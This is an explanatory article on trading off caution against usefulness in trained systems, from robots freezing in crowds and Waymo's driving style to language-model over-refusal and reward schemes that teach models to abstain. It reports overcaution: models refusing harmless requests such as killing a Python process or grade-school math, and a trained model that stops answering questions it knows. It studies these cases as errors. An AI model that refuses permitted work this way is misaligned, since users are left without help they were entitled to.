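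An agent early in training can still freeze under this system, because standing still satisfies any limit on collisions. But once the robot in the lobby stops moving, its collision rate drops below the 5% limit, the penalty falls, and crossing may become worthwhile again. If the limit is zero, the collision rate can never drop below it, so the penalty can rise but never fall, and the robot may stay frozen.

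Limits can also be easier to set than penalty weights. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) compared the two for a robot that follows a person through a crowd. Changing the limits changed the robot's behavior predictably, whereas changing the penalty weights had inconsistent and sometimes counterintuitive effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies a similar idea to attainable utility preservation by adjusting λ during operation to control how often bad outcomes occur over the long term.

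*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) studies what happens when the limit is zero. In its example, an agent earns its reward by entering a second state, where one action is harmful and the other is safe. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. But at first the agent sometimes takes the harmful one, so entering more often would increase expected harm. A method that puts reducing harm first will never make the agent enter more often. Under such a method, an agent that starts by entering 20% of the time can never earn more than 20% of the best possible reward, even after it has learned which action is safe.

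Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, requires each policy update to achieve only part of the possible reduction in harm, 75% in their main tests. This leaves room for the agent to learn the safe action instead of learning to stay away. They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on simulated robots. The table shows results for SB-TRPO and four of those methods on Point Goal, a task in which a robot has to reach targets among hazards. The reward column counts any episode with a safety violation as zero.

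| Method | Episodes with no violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 |

CPO and C-TRPO ignore the reward whenever the agent is over the limit. They produced the safest but least useful robots here. The reward is mainly for getting closer to the target, so a robot that never moved should score about zero. These robots scored below zero, so they seem to have moved away from the targets, perhaps while avoiding the hazards.

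SB-TRPO earned much more reward, but its robot still broke the safety rule in about a third of episodes. If the hazards were people, a robot that did nothing would be better than any of these. Wagner and colleagues recommend using their method with other safeguards.

Loosening the limit didn't solve the problem for the other methods. When Wagner and colleagues raised it from 0 to 15, the robots became much less safe on the easier tasks and gained little extra reward. On the harder tasks they gained modestly more reward but also became clearly less safe. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) similarly found that looser limits made robots faster and more aggressive, but worsened their success and collision rates. It recommends the lowest limit at which training still works.

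### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot can freeze even if it was never trained with reinforcement learning. Many robots instead use a planner, a program that predicts where people will go and looks for a clear path. In a dense crowd, the planner may classify every path as unsafe, so the robot stops. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot problem," and *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) addressed it.

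Part of the problem is that predictions become less certain further into the future. Suppose two people are walking down a corridor 4 meters wide. Each is 0.6 meters across, and the area where each might be grows by 0.3 meters on both sides every second. After three seconds, each area is 2.4 meters wide, and together they can block the whole corridor. A planner that rejects any path with some risk of collision then won't move.

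Better predictions alone won't keep a robot from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier arguments that a robot could freeze even if it knew exactly where each person was going. In a packed station there may be no gap until someone steps aside, so the planner has to account for people making room for each other. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) took another approach in *Frozone*, building a planner that predicts where the robot might freeze and steers around that area. They report that it reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios.

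### Charging for delay

Designers can also penalize inaction. If the robot in the lobby lost 10 points for standing still, the beginner's attempts, at −8 points each, would be the better choice. But the penalty also applies when waiting is right. If a crowd raises a skilled robot's collision risk to 25%, crossing is worth −5 points, so the robot should wait if waiting carries no penalty but cross if waiting loses it 10 points. If waiting lost it 50 points, as much as a collision, crossing would never be the worse choice, however likely a collision was.

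In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated service robot that gained 50 points for reaching its goal and lost 50 for colliding or running out of time after 20 seconds. It also earned a little for moving forward. With five pedestrians in the room, it ran out of time in 0.3% of episodes and collided with a pedestrian in 4.5%. With ten, it ran out of time in 0.4% and collided in 17.4%. Malmir and colleagues think the rewards probably contributed to both results by making waiting unattractive.

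The simulated pedestrians are another reason. They steer around a robot in front of them but don't slow down for it. In 38% of the collisions with ten pedestrians, the robot was barely moving. Malmir and colleagues then added a rule that stopped the trained robot from driving forward whenever a collision seemed too close. The results with ten pedestrians were:

| Stop when a collision may be this close | Reached the goal | Hit a pedestrian | Ran out of time |
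|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 79.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 second | 76.0% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 seconds | 68.0% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| 2 seconds | 52.9% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

Making the robot a little more cautious helped slightly, but caution beyond that led to more collisions, because people walked into the robot when it stopped. Malmir and colleagues expect a temporary stop to be the safer failure among real people. The table is therefore better evidence of how these simulated pedestrians behave than of how cautious a robot should be in a hospital corridor.

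Better information, combined with an added penalty, reduced collisions without making the robot freeze. Malmir and colleagues trained four policies with an estimate of the time until a possible collision and a penalty for letting that time get short, and four policies with neither. With ten pedestrians, the first group collided in 18.4% of episodes and the second in 24.2%, while all eight policies ran out of time in fewer than 1.5%. Because the first group had both the estimate and the penalty, the experiment can't separate their effects.

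Penalizing delay didn't guarantee movement either. Six of those eight policies stood still when the room was empty, although their training had included empty rooms and they moved normally when at least one pedestrian was present. Engineers could easily miss this if they counted only collisions. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) therefore also records the share of time a robot spends almost motionless.

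A designer can try to penalize only unnecessary waiting. The driving program in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for a collision. This approach depends on how well the program can distinguish unnecessary stops from necessary ones.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has deliberately made its robotaxis less cautious. According to an extract published by Human Progress, one San Francisco passenger used to avoid taking them downtown and once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company has been trying to make the cars "confidently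 assertive." He says that overly passive cars become disruptive and that Waymo needed the change to expand in such a busy city.

Waymo hasn't attributed its cars' earlier caution to penalties in training, and it could have come from rules that engineers wrote by hand. Either way, the company had to weigh the same two errors. A car that waits too long is less likely to crash, but it holds up its passenger and everyone behind it.

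Waymo's more assertive driving style also has drawbacks. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes cars that start rolling at a crosswalk before a pedestrian has cleared the road, which is technically illegal. electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) describes cars making illegal U-turns and not stopping completely at stop signs. Federal regulators have investigated whether Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, and schools in Austin reported 19 violations, according to MotorBiscuit. The more assertive software may not have caused those violations.

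Waymo claims that its cars have 91% fewer accidents than human drivers over roughly 100 million miles, SlashGear reports. That figure can't show whether the cars became more dangerous when they became more assertive, because it doesn't compare accident rates before and after the change. The right amount of caution also depends on the situation. A car that waits behind a furniture van wastes a few minutes, while one that passes a stopped school bus could kill a child. Making the car more assertive everywhere would fix the first problem and worsen the second, so the software has to tell these situations apart.

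## Language models that refuse harmless requests

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a bomb. This training also leads models to refuse some requests that only sound dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. A tester asked "How do I kill a Python process?", which means how to stop a running computer program. The model declined to explain "how to harm or kill any living being, including a Python process."

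Refusing a harmless request is an error of omission, while giving a harmful answer is an error of commission. A harmful answer can injure someone and make the news, whereas a programmer who is refused help with stopping a stuck program just looks up the command elsewhere. Developers have good reason to penalize harmful answers more heavily, but they can easily overdo it.

### How training produces refusals

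A newly built language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it requests paired with good replies and adjust it to make such replies more likely. Some examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same request. A second program learns to predict which reply people prefer, and its predictions become the model's reward.

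Human feedback made some early assistants evasive. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had people compare pairs of replies, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, people tried to provoke the assistant into saying something harmful. A reply like "I can't answer that" was never the more harmful one, so it was unlikely to lose the comparison. The payoff from a right action (B in the threshold formula) was close to zero for these requests, so refusing was the safest choice whenever an answer had any chance of looking harmful.

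Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an assistant that often refused to discuss controversial subjects and, after one objectionable question, could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic attributed this to raters rewarding evasion. It replaced their harmlessness judgments with those of a model that followed written principles, and aimed for an assistant that explains its objections instead of dodging the question. When people compared the finished assistants, Anthropic asked them to prefer a thoughtful objection to an evasive reply if both were harmless.

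### Measuring over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, researchers collect harmless prompts that sound dangerous and count how many a model refuses. XSTest, from 2023, contains 250 such prompts, written by hand, along with similar prompts that are harmful, so a model can't do well on the whole test by answering everything or refusing everything. OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts that a program generated, including 1,319 hard ones that even strong models tend to refuse.

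A model's refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion adjustable weights, refused 11% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts in Al Hasan and Biswas's tests. In *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the same model refused 5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 67% of those taken from OR-Bench, apparently from its hard subset. The prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users' questions get refused. They are more useful for comparing models on the same test.

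Qi and colleagues' figures also show that a model's refusal rate on harmful prompts is a poor guide to how often it refuses harmless ones. Averaged over three tests of each kind, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 each refused more than 99% of the harmful prompts, but Llama 3 refused 33% of the harmless ones, Gemma 2 41% and Qwen3 15%. The harmful prompts were mostly blatant, so the models might differ more on subtle harmful prompts.

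### Both errors in 22 models

Al Hasan and Biswas measured both errors in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their text counts 21 models, but their results list 22. They collected more than 7.1 million replies to four sets of prompts. Two of the models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, also judged whether each reply was a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer. The table shows some of the results on OR-Bench.

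| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all the models, the correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered harmful ones was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one rate barely predicts the other. That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both. Without it, the correlation in the published OR-Bench figures is about −0.38. With so few models, that could still be chance, but it is what one would expect if models that refuse less also tend to answer more harmful prompts.

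From Llama 3 to Llama 3.3, refusals of harmless prompts almost disappeared and harmful answers became more common, as if Meta had mainly moved the threshold for refusing, though Llama 3.3 is also a much larger model. Qwen 2 gave far fewer harmful answers than Qwen 1.5 but refused more harmless prompts. Qwen 2.5 then brought those refusals back down without giving more harmful answers. In signal detection terms, the Qwen models became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

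The two judges agreed closely on how often each model refused harmless requests (a correlation of 0.99), but much less on how often it gave harmful answers (0.36). On the same test, one judge found ten times as many harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B as the other did. With police and bankers, errors of omission were harder to count than other errors. Language model testers can count omissions more reliably than the harm that refusals prevent, because they know in advance that the prompts are harmless.

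Language models refuse harmless prompts about some groups of people more often than prompts about others. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. When someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B replied that it could not say anything that might seem discriminatory.

### Learning the wrong cue

Experiments show that safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models, each on 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Afterward, the two larger models replied safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest to a little over 70%. But the three models refused between 21% and 34% of XSTest's harmless prompts. For a while during training, the smallest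 model had about a 10% chance of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms.

Lu and colleagues explain this by looking at what one training step does. A step that makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful prompt x changes its weights, which also changes its replies to other prompts. For another prompt x′, the chance of a refusal rises by an amount roughly proportional to

K(x′, x),

which measures how far the replies to the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 prompts of each kind. It was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded alarming, and it stayed high throughout training. So a thousand examples of refusing harmful requests also taught the models to refuse the alarming ones.

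Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the wording that leads models to refuse harmless requests. A harmful request contains many harmless words, such as "Can you help me," and training a model to refuse the request also links those words, which the paper calls refusal triggers, to refusing. To isolate these triggers, the researchers had another model rewrite harmful training requests to remove only the harm. For example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally.

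A version of Llama 3 at first refused 4% of these rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. It still refused 71% when ordinary requests with helpful answers carried 80% of the weight in training. The refusal rate fell to 45% when the rewritten requests were reworded again to leave out details, so that they looked less like the harmful originals.

Xue and colleagues then changed the harmless examples used in training. They trained one version of the model on about 22,000 ordinary requests and another on 248 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones.

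| Result | Before training | With ordinary requests | With similar harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

No developer would release a model that refuses 96% of grade-school math problems, so the middle column is better evidence about the mechanism than about commercial products. The 248 examples helped a great deal. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the level before training, but most of their figures are still above it. The model also complied with more harmful requests.

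### Cheap refusals or poor generalization

Over-refusal has two main explanations. One is that training penalizes the refusal of harmless requests only slightly or not at all, so a model could estimate the risk of each request correctly and still refuse whenever there was some chance of harm. The other is that models generalize poorly, reacting to words such as "kill" instead of to what the request means.

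If models refused harmless requests only because refusing carries little penalty, they would mostly refuse ambiguous ones, such as a question about which medicines are dangerous together. Rewarding answers more would then bring back harmful answers along with harmless ones. If the problem is poor generalization, refusals should depend on wording even when the meaning is clear, and teaching the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones should reduce both needless refusals and harmful answers.

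The refused math problems and the Python question point to poor generalization, since nobody who understood them would see a risk. But how heavily training penalizes refusals also matters. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples, of which 100 were alarming but harmless prompts with helpful answers. The share of hard OR-Bench prompts it answered rose from 26% to 66%, while its safe replies on one set of harmful prompts fell from 99.8% to 97.9%. This is roughly what one would expect from penalizing refusals more heavily.

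Lu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound similar. Before the usual safety training, they used contrastive training, which compares pairs of prompts and adjusts the model's internal representations of them. It moves the representations of harmful prompts away from those of similar-sounding harmless ones, and moves those of the same kind closer together.

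After safety training alone, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 34% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Adding 250 alarming but harmless prompts to that training raised the figure to 53%. Using the same 250 prompts for contrastive training raised it to 71%, while safe replies to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. The contrastive stage also used 500 extra harmful prompts, so the comparison is not quite equal. Because the 250 harmless prompts came from XSTest, results on other tests are better evidence of what the model learned than results on XSTest.

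The smallest model answered more harmless prompts on all five tests and gave safe replies to 81% of harmful ones, up from 72%. In Llama 3 8B, safe replies fell from 93% to 91%, and scores on several general-knowledge tests dropped.

Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they tried Lu and colleagues' method on older models. On Gemma 7B, it raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered only from 70% to 72%, and safe replies to harmful prompts fell slightly. Their own method combines contrastive training with a change to the updates the model makes from alarming but harmless examples. It removes the part of each update that lies along the directions in which harmful examples push the weights. With this method, Gemma answered 92% of the XSTest prompts, and its safe replies on a set of 100 harmful prompts rose from 90% to 97%. On Llama 2 7B, the method raised the share of hard OR-Bench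 prompts answered to 77%, with a small loss of safety on one of the two tests.

So better discrimination has reduced both errors at once, though only in some models and with modest improvements in safety. Chen and colleagues also found a sign that Llama 2 7B already had part of this ability. Harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones formed visibly separate groups in its middle layers and overlapped more in the later ones. The model may have been able to tell many of them apart without using the difference in its reply. If so, the two explanations are connected, because a model is unlikely to learn to use a distinction that training never rewards.

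A stronger test would train many copies of one model on the same harmful requests, varying the reward for answering harmless requests and how closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. If only the reward mattered, the copies' error rates would all fall on a single curve, where fewer errors of one kind meant more of the other. If the examples improved the model's judgment, they would shift the whole curve toward fewer errors of both kinds. Xue and colleagues measured a few such points. When they made the harmless examples less similar to the harmful requests, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 60%, while harmful requests not refused fell from 8% to 4%. Some of the benefit of similar examples may therefore have come from making the model more willing to answer requests of every kind.

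On present evidence, poor generalization best explains which harmless requests small models refuse. Cheap refusals explain why training leaves the mistake uncorrected.

### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a way to discourage refusals without rewarding harmful answers. Earlier training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. Safe-completion training instead scores the reply for safety and helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward.

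Suppose someone asks which common medicines are dangerous together. The questioner may be a worried parent or may want to hurt someone. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful doses | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| General warnings and the number of a poison helpline | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The method gives little reward for either an unsafe reply, however helpful, or a bare refusal, however safe. The model can instead give partial help that stays within safe limits. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5 and reports that it made replies more helpful and the remaining failures less severe. Those results come from the company's own tests, and the method depends on a grader that can detect when partial help is still dangerous.

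Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, changed the reward for models that write out their reasoning before answering. They argue that this reasoning often only justifies a refusal the model would have given anyway. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the model for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness. The idea is that a model that has examined the harmful interpretation of a request can better recognize when a harmless one fits.

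When a single reward covered both the reasoning and the answer, the reasoning became increasingly harmful, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the two separately worked better, much as it did for OpenAI's confessions. Kim and Kumar's small model scored 0.930 on a measure that combines safety with willingness to answer harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for the outcome. The combined score doesn't show which kind of error became less common. The method also produces harmful reasoning by design, so a developer would have to be careful about who can read it.

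The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 states that an unhelpful reply is not automatically safe, because failing to help has its own downsides. Its examples of overcaution include citing unlikely harms, adding needless warnings, lecturing when no one asked, and assuming bad intentions on thin evidence. The document doesn't set the penalties in training, but it gives the people who design the training a reason to count needless refusals as errors, along with harmful replies.

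### What Anthropic reports about its latest models

Developers publish some of their own measurements of refusal rates in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. The rates for ordinary conversation are now very low. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model refused 0.04% of harmless requests that came with plenty of context, or one in 2,500. Requests without context may be refused more often, because their harmless purpose is harder to recognize.

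Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and high rates of harmless replies to single harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, says the model "rarely over-refused benign requests." Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless replies to harmful requests than Opus 5 did, mainly to requests about illegal drugs.

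The two errors still trade off when models work as agents on computer security. In tests of coding agents, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious ones least often. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards that protect the released product. In both cases, the change seems to come more from a shift in the threshold for refusing than from better recognition of malicious requests.

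Those safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. They can block a harmless request even when the model would have answered it, so a model's own refusal rate can understate how often users are turned away. Anthropic acknowledges that the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless or borderline uses. It chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable. It says the classifiers make fewer mistakes than those on Fable 5 did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

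### When refusing too much is worth it

Mowshowitz attacked one-sided penalties in "Asymmetric Justice," but he defends this one. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he estimates that Fable 5's safeguards interrupt about 5% of a typical user's requests, although he had hardly triggered them himself. A user whose biology question triggers them gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic would not have released such a capable model without the safeguards, so the realistic alternative to losing access to the model 5% of the time is losing it all the time.

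Mowshowitz may be right about Anthropic's choice, but that doesn't show that 5% is necessary. Any company could defend any level of caution by saying that it would otherwise release nothing. He himself wants Anthropic to cut the figure to 1% and then 0.1%.

A stronger argument rests on the size of the possible harm. Suppose users ask a million biology questions, and 10 of them come from people planning an attack. A classifier blocks nine of those, along with 5% of the harmless questions, or about 50,000. Using it is worthwhile if the harm from answering one dangerous question is more than about 5,600 times the benefit of answering a harmless one. The harm from helping with a weapon that could kill thousands of people would easily exceed that threshold, but the harm from helping to write an insult would not.

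Blocking only 1% of harmless questions would lower the required ratio to about 1,100. Giving blocked users an answer from an older model would also lower it. If that answer is 90% as useful, each mistake loses a tenth as much value, and the ratio falls to about 560 even when 5% of harmless questions are blocked.

The calculation assumes that a dangerous answer would lead to harm. If only one attacker in a thousand could succeed with the model's help but not without it, each dangerous answer would do a thousandth as much harm on average. Anthropic's constitution applies similar reasoning to everyone who might plausibly send a given request. It says that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one person in a million would misuse the answer, and that others are worth doing even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the answers can do little damage.

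Refusals can also do harm, especially in computer security, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. A company that can't get help finding a flaw in its software may leave it open to an attacker. In response to this problem, Anthropic designed Opus 5's safeguards to let any user search for flaws in source code, the readable form in which programmers write software. The safeguards still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches its users, because attackers make more use of those searches.

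## Language models trained to say “I don't know”

Language models often produce confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Developers can penalize false answers to encourage a model to abstain when it is unsure. But *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that such a penalty can also teach a model to stop answering questions it gets right more than 90% of the time.

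### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and a blank both earn 0. A student with a 5% chance of being right gains 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank, so she should always guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests for language models work this way, so developers who want high scores on those tests have a reason to build models that guess.

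They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. This is the threshold formula solved for the penalty, so answering pays only when the model's chance of being right is above t. A target of 75%, for example, gives a penalty of 3. (Their text gives 2, which doesn't fit their formula.)

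Stating the target matters because the right amount of caution depends on it. A good model would answer many questions at a target of 50% and few at 90%. If the instructions omit the target, the test favors whichever model happens to be as cautious as the graders wanted. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the real harm of a mistake, but that harm varies by user and application, so they accept somewhat arbitrary targets.

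They also want the penalty included in the main tests that developers compete on, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. A later version of their argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

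### Using the same rule in training

The proposal is for tests, but developers can also use its scoring rule as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one, and gets 0 for abstaining. Che and colleagues often set λ at 4.5, which gives a confidence threshold for answering of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%.

Suppose half of the training questions are easy ones that the model gets right 90% of the time, and half are hard ones that it gets right 20% of the time. Answering an easy question is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points on average. Answering a hard one is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4 points.

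| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.475 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.225 |

A rational test-taker who could tell easy questions from hard ones would answer only the easy ones. But training changes the model in small steps, without finding the best policy in advance. Each step slightly improves the current model's score, and these steps can first lead the model to say “I don't know” to every question.

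### How the hard questions silence the easy ones

Suppose the model answers with probability P and otherwise says "I don't know." Inside the model, a number v determines this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)).

The model answers about 88% of the time when v is 2 and about 1% of the time when v is −4.6. The value of v depends partly on the question and partly on the model's general tendency to answer, which is the same for all questions.

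Each attempt at an easy question slightly raises the model's general tendency to answer, and each attempt at a hard one lowers it much more. The average change is proportional to −1.475, so the tendency falls and the model becomes less likely to answer the easy questions too. The model can also learn to treat easy and hard questions differently, but this happens much more slowly in Che and colleagues' analysis.

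Once the model rarely answers, it has little to learn from. If it answers only 0.1% of the time and training samples eight responses to a question, there is a 99.2% chance that all eight say "I don't know." They all score 0, so training doesn't favor any of them over the others. Robots that stand still to avoid collisions similarly lose the chance to practice.

The size of the push on v equals P(1 − P) multiplied by what answering is worth. As P approaches zero, so does the push, even for an easy question that would be worth answering.

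### Why the usual safeguard fails

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and they might expect it to prevent this collapse. The penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's responses now differ from those of the original. Che and colleagues call it the KL anchor. If v₀ is the original value of v, the anchor pulls v back up with a force of

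β × P(1 − P) × (v₀ − v).

The factor P(1 − P) appears here too, so the anchor's pull disappears along with the push from the reward. The table shows the example with β = 0.01, assuming for simplicity that P is the same for every question and starts at 88%.

| Chance of answering | Downward push from the reward | Upward pull from the anchor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.156 | 0 | −1.30 |
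| 50% | 0.369 | 0.005 | −0.74 |
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.0007 | −0.015 |
| 0.01% | 0.00015 | 0.00001 | −0.00015 |

Meanwhile the average reward rises from −1.30 to almost zero, so a developer who watches only that number will think training is going well. Silence does score better under this rule than the original model did. But the model could have scored 0.225 by answering the easy questions, and it has stopped answering those too.

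The anchor only slightly penalizes a model for always saying "I don't know", because the original model already said it 12% of the time. The KL divergence of a model that always says it from the original is ln(1 / 0.12), or about 2.1, which makes the penalty only 0.02 points, compared with the 1.30 points the model gains by switching to that answer.

Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would help, because it would average over the original model's responses. Those are mostly answers, so the penalty would grow without limit as the new model stopped giving them. Che and colleagues show that this would keep the answer rate above a level roughly proportional to β. In the example that level is only about 0.6%, which would leave some answers for the model to learn from but too few to make it useful.

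Che and colleagues find that the collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share part of the tendency to answer, and the model can choose to abstain during training. If each question had its own v, it would rise for easy questions and fall for hard ones. If λ were 1, answering would be worth 0.8 on easy questions and −0.6 on hard ones, so the average push would be upward. With this mix of questions, the average push turns downward when λ exceeds about 1.2.

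They also simulated models with some ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. With λ at 4.5, the best policy would have been to answer between 4% and 47% of questions, depending on how well the model could tell them apart. After 10,000 units of training time, none of the models answered any questions when they had to take the more probable action, answering or abstaining.

### How comparing responses can change the penalty

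A popular training method called GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can cancel the penalty the designer chose.

Suppose seven of eight responses say "I don't know" and the other is an answer. If the answer is right, it earns 1, the group's average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its adjusted score is 2.65. If it is wrong, it loses 4.5, the average is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so its adjusted score is −2.65. A wrong answer now counts as much as a right one, so the effective penalty is 1 whatever λ was, and the threshold falls from 82% to 50%.

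If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, answering it is worth −1.2 points under the chosen rule, so the model should abstain. But when answers are rare, this method pushes the model to answer more often. When several responses in each group are answers, the size of the penalty matters again and training pushes the model to answer less often. For a question with its own v, Che and colleagues calculate that the answer rate settles at a level that depends mainly on the size of the group. The model would then still give some wrong answers that the rule was meant to prevent.

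They confirmed this by exact calculation and by training a small decision component, with four adjustable numbers, attached to a language model that was kept fixed. They did not train a whole model, so it is still unknown how much this affects ordinary training.

Discarding groups in which every response got the same score doesn't solve the problem. Some developers do this and sample new groups so that every update contains useful information. Che and colleagues prove that, for the same number of sampled responses, the expected effect of the reward on the model stays the same. The model stops answering after fewer updates, but it takes just as many sampled responses to get there.

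### The experiments

To test for the collapse in a whole language model, Che and colleagues trained the small Qwen2.5-1.5B on short trivia questions. On 80% of the training questions, the model was right only 15% to 35% of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. It had to begin each response with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer. The training did not divide scores by their standard deviation.

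They then looked at 500 similar questions that the model had not trained on and usually got right. At first the median chance that it would answer one of them was 100%. After ten updates the median was below 1%, and after 8,000, when training ended, it was at most 0.002%. All three runs had the same result.

The model retained the answers. When the researchers forced it to respond, it was right 94% to 97% of the time on average throughout training.

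In three control runs, the researchers used the same questions and random choices but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping their KL anchor. The median chance of answering stayed at 100% in all three. The silence in the ordinary runs therefore came from penalties for hard questions spreading to easy ones, as the theory predicts. At the end of the ordinary runs, the reward signal on a fixed set of questions was exactly zero and the anchor's pull was almost zero, while the reward signal in the control runs was still strong.

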